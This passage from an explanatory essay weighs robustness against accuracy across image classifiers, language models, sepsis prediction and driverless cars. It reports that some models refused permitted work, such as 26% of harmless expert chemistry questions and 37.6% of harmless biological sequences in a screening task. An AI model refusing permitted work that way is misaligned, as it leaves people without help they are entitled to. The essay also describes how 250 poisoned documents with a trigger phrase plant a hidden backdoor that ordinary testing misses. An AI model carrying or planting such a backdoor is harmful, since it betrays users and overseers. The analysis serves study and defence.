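VanillaBench finds that robustness comes with lower accuracy, while Miller and colleagues find that more accurate models usually also do better under shift. These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of change and partly because they compare different pairs of models. The table illustrates this with four invented X-ray classifiers. "Robust" means adversarially trained, and the values in the last column follow a straight line like the one Recht and colleagues found.

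| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 90% | 1% | 80% |
| Small, robust | 82% | 45% | 68% |
| Large, ordinary | 96% | 1% | 89% |
| Large, robust | 92% | 60% | 83% |

A hospital that replaces the small ordinary model with the large robust one improves on all three measures. But for a model of a given size, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, by 8 points for the small model and 4 for the large one. It also lowers accuracy at the second hospital, by 12 and 6 points respectively, because the robust models do no better there than their clean accuracy predicts.

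The real results follow the same pattern. Between 2019 and 2024, larger networks and more data raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the 2024 robust models in VanillaBench are still less accurate than the best ordinary models.

### What a correlation across models cannot show

A correlation across models depends on which models are in the collection, and a different collection can reverse it. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack would rise together in a survey of only the small ordinary and large robust classifiers, but would move in opposite directions in a survey of only the small robust and large ordinary ones. The actual losses in clean accuracy, 8 and 4 points, couldn't be measured from either survey, because that requires comparing training methods at a fixed model size. Published collections have this problem too, since developers choose the architecture, data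 and training method together, and tend to publish models that score well.

General ability can also make unrelated kinds of robustness look connected. If larger models do better on every test, their scores under two different shifts will be correlated even if handling the first shift doesn't help with the second. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts, then measures the correlation between the remainders. In the invented table, nothing would remain in the last column, because clean accuracy predicts it completely.

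All of these studies measure accuracy on inputs that have a correct label, so they mostly concern the second requirement. For the third, a chest X-ray classifier needs to detect that a picture of a knee is not a chest X-ray. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image models on how well standard detection methods can use their outputs to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Up to a clean accuracy of 76.2%, that of an ordinary ResNet-50, more accurate models gave better detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76.2%, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Many of the models in the lower range were adversarially trained, so the positive correlation there may partly reflect their training method.

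## Experiments on language models: consistency, poisoned data and refusals

Nobody can write down the assumed model for a general-purpose language model, so experimenters pick one departure from ordinary use and measure its effect. They may reword a question, plant bad documents in the training data, or send requests that the developer wants the model to refuse. Developers give up different things for robustness in these cases, often something other than accuracy.

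### Easy questions with sixteen answers

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but require the same reasoning.

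On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions in Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" correctly. The exam's main score is stricter, because a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By this rule, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five solved every family at least once, so they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability.

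The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors cluster in a few families. In the 7.6% of families where it made any error, it got about 29% of answers wrong (2.2% / 7.6%), or four to five out of 16.

This clustering matters for long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if the errors compound. If errors are independent and each step has 97% accuracy, a 23-step task fails more often than it succeeds. If errors are clustered, tasks that include one of the model's weak spots fail often and other tasks rarely fail. The main weak spot on the exam's questions is visual perception, which accounted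 for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or paths and miscounted objects.

The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had answered it wrongly in four tries. People also get some of the questions wrong. Human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt at the original questions, which is below the best models, though that figure doesn't show how consistent people would be over 16 answers. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant gains by the leading models over the previous six months.

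The exam is also limited as a test of Huber's second requirement because its score does not distinguish between the reasons a model can fail a family. The model may answer differently because the wording or the picture changed, or it may give different answers to the same words on a second try.

### The effect of wording alone

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in existing tests without changing the right answers, to isolate the effect of wording. People and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table gives the average loss in percentage points across six multiple-choice tests for the most damaging change of each type.

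| Model | Typos, spacing and similar noise | Special characters around the question | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's accuracy, including that of the two commercial models, which were among the strongest of late 2025. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may make questions easier, because the language model that wrote them tends to standardise wording. The models had to reply with a single letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may overstate the losses of a model that can reason before answering.

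An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If pᵢ is the share of wordings under which the model answers question i correctly, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second reflects changes in the answer to the same question. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the second part divided by the total. Suppose one model gets the same 80 out of 100 questions right under every wording and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its accuracy is 80% and its brittleness is zero. Another model gets every question right under 80% of the wordings. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its brittleness is 100%. The highest brittleness they measured was about 50%. They ran each question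 once per wording, so this figure may include some random variation unrelated to wording.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) counted the individual changes in eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One language model wrote the rewordings and another discarded those that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B got 94.8% right as originally worded. It got 99.0% right in at least one wording, but only 38.0% right in every wording.

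The last figure is a kind of robust accuracy, with a fixed list of rewordings in place of an attacker. The losses in Brittlebench compare average scores, so they are closer to the X-ray classifier's loss of accuracy at a second hospital. The two measures can differ widely for the same model. A model with a 95% chance of answering each rewording correctly, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

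Some of the 57-point fall may come from faulty rewordings. No person checked that the rewordings kept the original meaning, and using other models to write, check and mark them reduced the average share of problems with a lost answer from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. One printed example turns statements about the thickness of four books into questions, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The printed text is abridged and leaves out the thicknesses, so a reader can't tell whether Phi-4 was wrong.

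Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because they lose far more correct answers than they gain when the wording changes. Much of this follows from arithmetic, since a model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points but lose 95, while a model that scores 10% can lose only 10. A fairer comparison is the share of a model's correct answers that stay correct under every rewording, and by this measure better models are if anything less sensitive to wording. On GSM8K the share was 40% for GPT-OSS-20B and 6% for Mistral-7B, which scored 48.4% on the original wording. The strongest models also kept the largest share on a harder mathematics test, though the pattern was less clear on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

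In some tests, paraphrasing noticeably lowers average accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on reworded school science questions. Some researchers take such losses as a sign that a model has memorised the test. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) points out that models also correctly answer many paraphrased questions that they got wrong in the original wording, which memorising that wording cannot explain.

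### What consistency costs

A simple remedy is to ask the same question in several ways and average the answers. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests this on models that score the progress made in a recorded attempt at a task. Averaging the scores over five extra paraphrases of each instruction reduced both the disagreement and the error. This takes more computing, since the model has to run several times for each score.

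The error falls for a mathematical reason. For a set of paraphrases with the same true score,

average squared error = (average score − true score)² + variance of the scores.

If the true score is 0.6 and the model gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for three paraphrases, the error comes entirely from the variance, and averaging the three scores removes it. Training can have a similar effect without repeated runs. When the same study added a penalty on this variance to the usual training loss of Qwen3-VL-4B, the model's consistency and accuracy both improved substantially.

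The formula also shows how such training can go wrong, because a model can reduce the variance to zero by moving the average away from the truth. This happened in an experiment described in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model answered yes-or-no questions about medical images, and the researchers first trained it only to give the same answer to every paraphrase. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then changed the loss to

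inconsistency between paraphrases + λ × error on the original and the paraphrase.

This resembles the loss in TRADES, but it uses a paraphrase where TRADES uses the worst-case alteration of an image, and it puts the adjustable weight on the accuracy term instead of the robustness term.

With a suitable loss function, training for consistency does not seem to reduce accuracy much. Training data commonly includes several paraphrases of each prompt, but these can interfere with one another by pushing the model's weights in different directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) presents two methods that resolve these conflicts when combining the updates. In fully fine-tuned models, they nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, with little loss of overall accuracy.

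The evidence covers only a few small models, but it suggests that the main drawback of making a model robust to rewording is the extra computing needed during training or for each answer. This is probably because the choice between two equivalent wordings carries no information about the right answer, unlike the weak features in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

Letting a model compute more while it answers helps with some kinds of inconsistency more than others. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning raised scores much less for image questions than for text questions.

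### Poisoned training data

Rewording tests a finished model, whereas bad documents in the training data are closer to the contamination that Huber studied. Language models learn from huge collections of public web pages, and anyone can publish a web page.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a special condition. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

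Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison every size of model they tried, while 100 were not enough. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from more text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Dividing that by the number of tokens in a model's standard training set, about 20 per parameter, gives the poisoned fraction of its data.

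| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, this is one poisoned token in about 620,000. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of one widely used dataset, well over a thousand times the poisoned share of the largest model's data.

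In other experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. The team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. At poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack worked about equally well once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In a third group of experiments, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack required.

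### Comparison with the breakdown point

The median's breakdown point is nearly 50%, whereas the largest model acquired a backdoor when 0.00016% of its training data was poisoned. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow, the fraction needed shrinks towards zero, as it does for the ordinary mean.

The resemblance is only partial, because ruining the mean takes arbitrarily extreme readings. If 250 of n readings are each wrong by the same fixed amount, the mean shifts by 250/n times that amount, so collecting 20 times as much data makes the shift 20 times smaller. The poisoned documents were not arbitrarily extreme, yet 20 times as much clean text did not dilute their effect.

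One explanation is that the backdoor concerns only what follows the trigger, so the relevant fraction is the share of poisoned documents among those that contain the trigger. That share is 100% because only the attacker used the trigger, however much clean text the developers add elsewhere. No estimator has a breakdown point that high. Huber's simplex example is a milder version of the problem, because the bad readings had to make up only half of those at one corner. The concentration of poison around the trigger explains why adding clean data has little effect, but not why a model needs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents to learn the behaviour.

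The damage is also narrower than the kind a breakdown point describes, which makes an estimate useless for every purpose. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and in the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments even similar-looking phrases rarely set off the backdoor. Their average performance was intact, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

For the same reason, the guarantees of robust estimation would give little protection here. With contamination of 0.00016%, √ε is about 0.0013, so a filtering algorithm could estimate an average from the data almost perfectly. A model with a backdoor can also have a nearly perfect average loss, because its users almost never type the trigger. The model can satisfy Huber's first two requirements, as statisticians measure them, and still fail badly on a rare input chosen by an attacker.

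It is less certain how serious the failure would be in practice. Writing gibberish is a narrow effect, and more complex behaviour might need more poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their largest model is also much smaller than today's leading ones. They argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant the same number of documents. In their experiments, the required number stayed about the same up to 13 billion parameters, but whether attacks become easier also depends on how well developers screen their data.

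As with other contaminated data, the defender acts after the attacker and can inspect the dataset and the trained model. Screening billions of documents, searching a model for hidden triggers and training it further on clean text all take computing power, but they need not lower accuracy on ordinary requests unless the screening also discards a lot of good text. Souly and colleagues did not measure how much computing these defences take or how they affect accuracy.

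### Blocking harmful requests

A hostile request, such as one for help making a weapon, tests the third requirement in its newer sense, where a catastrophe means harm. The developer wants the model to refuse. A model that refused every request would be perfectly safe but useless, so a safeguard should also be judged by how many harmless requests it refuses.

When harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false refusals can make most refusals false. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests and ten harmful ones. Its safeguard blocks nine of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. That makes 5,000 false refusals, and only about one refusal in 557 stops a harmful request.

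The safeguard can still do more good than harm. If each harmful answer does harm H and each false refusal does harm c, this happens when 9H is greater than 5,000c, or when H is more than about 556 times c. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people is well above that threshold and a tasteless joke is below it, so the same safeguard can be well worth having for one kind of content and far too strict for another.

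Extra computing can improve the balance. The developer could have a larger model recheck the 5,009 refused requests, which are only about 0.5% of all requests. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms but let through one of the nine harmful requests, 500 false refusals and eight correct ones would remain.

Rates can also differ greatly between users in ways that an average doesn't show. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen for dangerous content, and reports that they greatly improved robustness without refusing a significant amount of user traffic. The false-refusal rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, but 26.05% on the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA, a test written for specialists.

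In the chatbot example, suppose that 1% of the million harmless requests resemble the GPQA questions. At a false refusal rate of 26%, these 10,000 requests produce 2,600 false refusals. If the rate for the other 990,000 is 0.24%, the overall rate is still 0.5%. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice that the chatbot was refusing about a quarter of chemists' harmless questions.

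Some of these refusals are avoidable. At a fixed level of robustness, Anthropic's larger classifiers generally refused fewer harmless chemistry questions than its smaller ones. Anthropic concludes that the high refusal rate on GPQA comes mainly from the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry rather than from a fundamental limit. Making these classifiers more robust reduces helpfulness, but a developer can recover some of that helpfulness by spending more on computing.

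A test in *BioFirewall* (2026) also suggests that false refusals are not simply a consequence of caution. Three Claude models had to screen biological sequences for hazards, and the test recorded how often each refused the task.

| Model | Refusals on toxins | Refusals on harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

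Opus 4.8 refused 82% fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet 5. It also refused slightly fewer toxins, but that difference could be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage and flagged no toxins. It objected only to a harmless sequence that contained invalid characters.

However, the refusals on toxins aren't clear successes, because the models' task was to judge each sequence and a refusal leaves the laboratory without a judgement. The comparison also covers only one task and three models that differ in many ways, so it can't show what made Opus 4.8 more selective.

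### Safe partial answers

Better classifiers cannot remove the trade-off entirely, because two people with different intentions may send the same words. A parent and a poisoner can both ask which household products give off toxic fumes when mixed. A safeguard that receives only the question must treat them alike. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues depends on a similar overlap between attacked and clean examples.

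A developer can avoid part of this problem by changing the answer instead of trying to guess the user's intention. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that scores the model's output. The reward falls in proportion to how severe the unsafe content is and rises with helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. In the example, the model could list the products to keep apart and explain what to do after an exposure, which is nearly everything the parent needs. It could leave out quantities and instructions for producing the gas, so that the answer would be of little use to the poisoner.

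OpenAI compared this method with refusal training in controlled experiments, and also compared GPT-5, which it trained with this method, with its earlier model o3. The method made answers to such dual-use requests safer and substantially more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the method caused the improvement, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training.

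Safety and helpfulness could improve together because refusal training had limited the model to two choices, answering in full or refusing. If a full answer to the household question scores 10 for helpfulness and 4 for danger, and a refusal scores zero on both, a developer limited to those choices has to accept the danger or give up all the help. A partial answer that scores 8 for helpfulness and 1 for danger is a better compromise than either for many purposes.

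*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method meant to make refusals more useful by adjusting a model's internal activity while the model writes. The model still refuses the same requests, but it explains why and suggests constructive alternatives.

Partial answers also make the remaining loss of usefulness harder to measure. If a toxicologist needs exact quantities and gets an answer without them, a developer who counts only refusals will treat the question as answered. To measure the loss, the developer has to ask specialists whether the answers were good enough for their work.

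## Records of systems in use: what happens far from the design conditions

A language model can refuse a doubtful request or answer only part of it. Similarly, other learned systems can decline to answer when conditions look unfamiliar and pass the case to a person or a simpler system, which engineers call abstention. This is the usual way of trying to meet Huber's third requirement, because a system that hands over the cases it cannot handle doesn't have to get them right. It also restores the diagnosis by an analyst that Huber expected for large deviations. But the system has to recognise which cases to hand over, and someone has to be free to take them.

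### A cost rule for abstention

Suppose a wrong label on a chest X-ray has a loss of 10 and referring the scan to a radiologist has a loss of 1. If the classifier has a probability p of being wrong about a scan, labelling it has an expected loss of 10p. This is less than 1 when p is below 10%, so the classifier should label the scan below that threshold and refer it above. In general, the threshold is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error.

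Referring difficult scans can reduce the total cost substantially. If an error costs 10 and a referral costs 1, the effect can be seen with a classifier that has a 2% chance of error on each of 900 scans and a 42% chance on each of another 100, for an overall accuracy of 94%. Answering every scan leads to about 60 errors and costs about 600. Referring the 100 difficult scans leaves about 18 errors and reduces the total cost to about 180 + 100 = 280.

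This calculation assumes that the radiologist is always right and always available. If the radiologist is wrong about 5% of the referred scans, the expected loss from a referral rises to 1.5 and the threshold to 15%. If a backlog delays treatment and raises the loss from a referral to 4, the threshold rises to 40%, and the classifier should classify many scans that it would normally refer.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

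A classifier can only estimate p. Its estimates are calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that it is wrong on about 5% of the scans for which it estimates a 5% chance of error. A shift can break this match. At the second hospital, the classifier might still estimate a 5% chance of error for scans that it gets wrong 25% of the time. It would answer these scans under the rule, with an average loss of 2.5 each, compared with 1 for a referral. The rule therefore gives the least protection when accuracy has fallen but reported confidence has not.

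Confidence can be even less informative for a picture of a knee, because a classifier with two labels has to divide 100% between them and may give "healthy" 99%. Developers can add a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data, but good calibration on ordinary scans does not imply good detection. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) describes tests of over 500 image models on wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images. The tests measured accuracy on familiar data, under mild shift and under attack, as well as calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Most training methods improved only one of these five measures. Fine-tuning large pretrained models and combining different models tended to improve them all, although CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, says pretraining slightly reduced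 accuracy on familiar data.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each health system, they found the threshold score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they could assess. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

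| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Each system had tuned the model on its own records, but the same score still meant different things in different places. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than with its own threshold of 14.

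The last two columns show the effect of abstaining. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. The advice is sensible, but at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases developed before the model had a usable score. Wong and colleagues left these cases out of their accuracy figures. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to 42%.

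The scores were also least informative for the sickest patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.95 for patients whom emergency staff had classed as less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care. In the first group 0.1% had sepsis, and in the second 18% did. Very ill patients probably resemble one another whether or not they have sepsis, which makes them harder to rank. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. A hospital that wants to use the cost rule must first measure how often its own patients with a given score have sepsis.

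### A sepsis predictor that relied on doctors' orders

A more basic problem with version 1 of the model was that it performed worse in outside testing than Epic had reported. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 sepsis patients whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

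The design assumption that failed was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The inputs also included antibiotic orders, which clinicians usually place once they suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

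| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before that point and before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the fall may be because less data is available so early in a stay. But much of the model's apparent performance came from information that clinicians had created by acting on their suspicions.

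The conditions at Michigan were close to those the model was built for, since these were ordinary patients in a large US hospital. Version 1's AUROC was still 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's figures, so it did not meet the second requirement. It kept producing scores with no sign that anything was wrong. The studies do not show whether it also failed the third requirement, because clinicians continued to examine and treat patients themselves, and nobody measured whether the alerts left patients worse off.

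The COVID-19 pandemic brought a much larger change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. At Michigan, the staff acted as the safeguard. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them.

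Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It predicts a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Mass General Brigham trained it on about 250,000 patient visits. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first reacted, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Making the model more robust required a better target and local data, and did not lower accuracy.

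False alarms remain common. Staff must handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will develop in the next 12 hours. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because clinicians saw the alerts and may have ordered more of the tests that help define a case. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians, and still found an AUROC of 0.89 with the same definition of sepsis. Neither study measured whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

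### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the collision from two reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane had struck the woman first, throwing her into the Cruise car's path. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off, reaching 7.7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath.

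The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should come to a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Cruise's software tried to reach one by pulling over. It had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a location error also kept the software from detecting that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

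Pulling over is safe only if the car can detect anyone in its way or underneath it. That assumption failed because the car's own body blocked its laser sensors' view close to the ground, and the software lost track of the woman. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person.

These conditions were far from what the designers had expected, and Cruise staff described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical", but the right response was simple. According to Cruise's own technical report, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car failed to meet the third requirement because it followed the procedure meant to satisfy it.

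A cruder safeguard prevented worse injuries. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and one wheel began to spin, which triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The safeguard worked because it did not require the software to recognise a person.

Remote workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for their help. He suggests that the designers may have made it pull over because earlier Cruise cars had been criticized for stopping and blocking traffic. He also advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. One of the reports is heavily redacted in places.

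### The Waymo cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before crossing and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions until help came, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

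The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that not every stop involved a dark signal, since cars also stopped in heavy traffic and behind other vehicles.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters responding to two fires. A public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

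A single dark signal is a small deviation, and Waymo had designed for it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith quotes the company as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time failed, because the power cut affected hundreds of cars at once and their requests arrived together.

A simple calculation shows how such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute. The workers can handle 1,200 requests an hour and receive at most 800, so delays are short. If a power cut raises the rate to three requests per hour of driving, the queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, since those cars alone make 1,200 requests an hour. The other 400 are waiting, each for about 20 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo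 declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars at a San Francisco hearing, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

The cost rule explains why each car's caution became harmful, as false refusals by language models can be. Asking for confirmation does little harm if the reply takes a few seconds, but much more if the car blocks a junction for 20 minutes. A car still set up for quick replies will ask too often, and every request lengthens the wait for the other cars.

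Most cars seem to have met the second requirement, and the city's filing mentions no collisions involving them. The fleet as a whole did not meet the third, because it obstructed emergency services when the city most needed them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Operational and software failures are hard to separate here, because Waymo's software was safe to use on a large scale only if the company had enough staff to respond to its requests.

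### Is there a safe default?

The Cruise car should not have moved, but some Waymo cars should have, so neither "always stop" nor "always pull over" would have been safe on both occasions.

A default that depends on the circumstances can do better than a fixed one. Suppose that moving a car does 1,000 units of harm if someone is trapped underneath, and that leaving it in a traffic lane does 5 units on average because it may block other vehicles. If q is the probability that someone is trapped, moving is better only when 1,000q is less than 5, so q must be below 0.5%. After an impact with an unidentified object, q is far above that threshold. It is far below it at a dark signal with no impact, where the remaining danger is the ordinary one of driving through traffic. To choose between the two defaults, the car therefore mainly needs to detect reliably whether it has hit something, and doesn't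 need to understand the scene fully.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone who may be underneath it. He considers a short wait for remote help justified even if it holds up traffic. For a car that has not hit anything, Smith wants to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not qualify for the level of automation Waymo claims.

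Smith also asks for better management of requests when there are more than remote workers can handle. Some of the Waymo cars were blocking one another, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Remote help may also be unavailable if a power cut disables the wireless network. A car then needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as driving out of the junction and parking.

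Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer requests. The city wants more, and has asked regulators to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows and to have companies test them with local agencies. According to a letter from the state regulator, CPUC (2026), Waymo supplied information on rider safety during disruptions after the regulator's staff asked for it.

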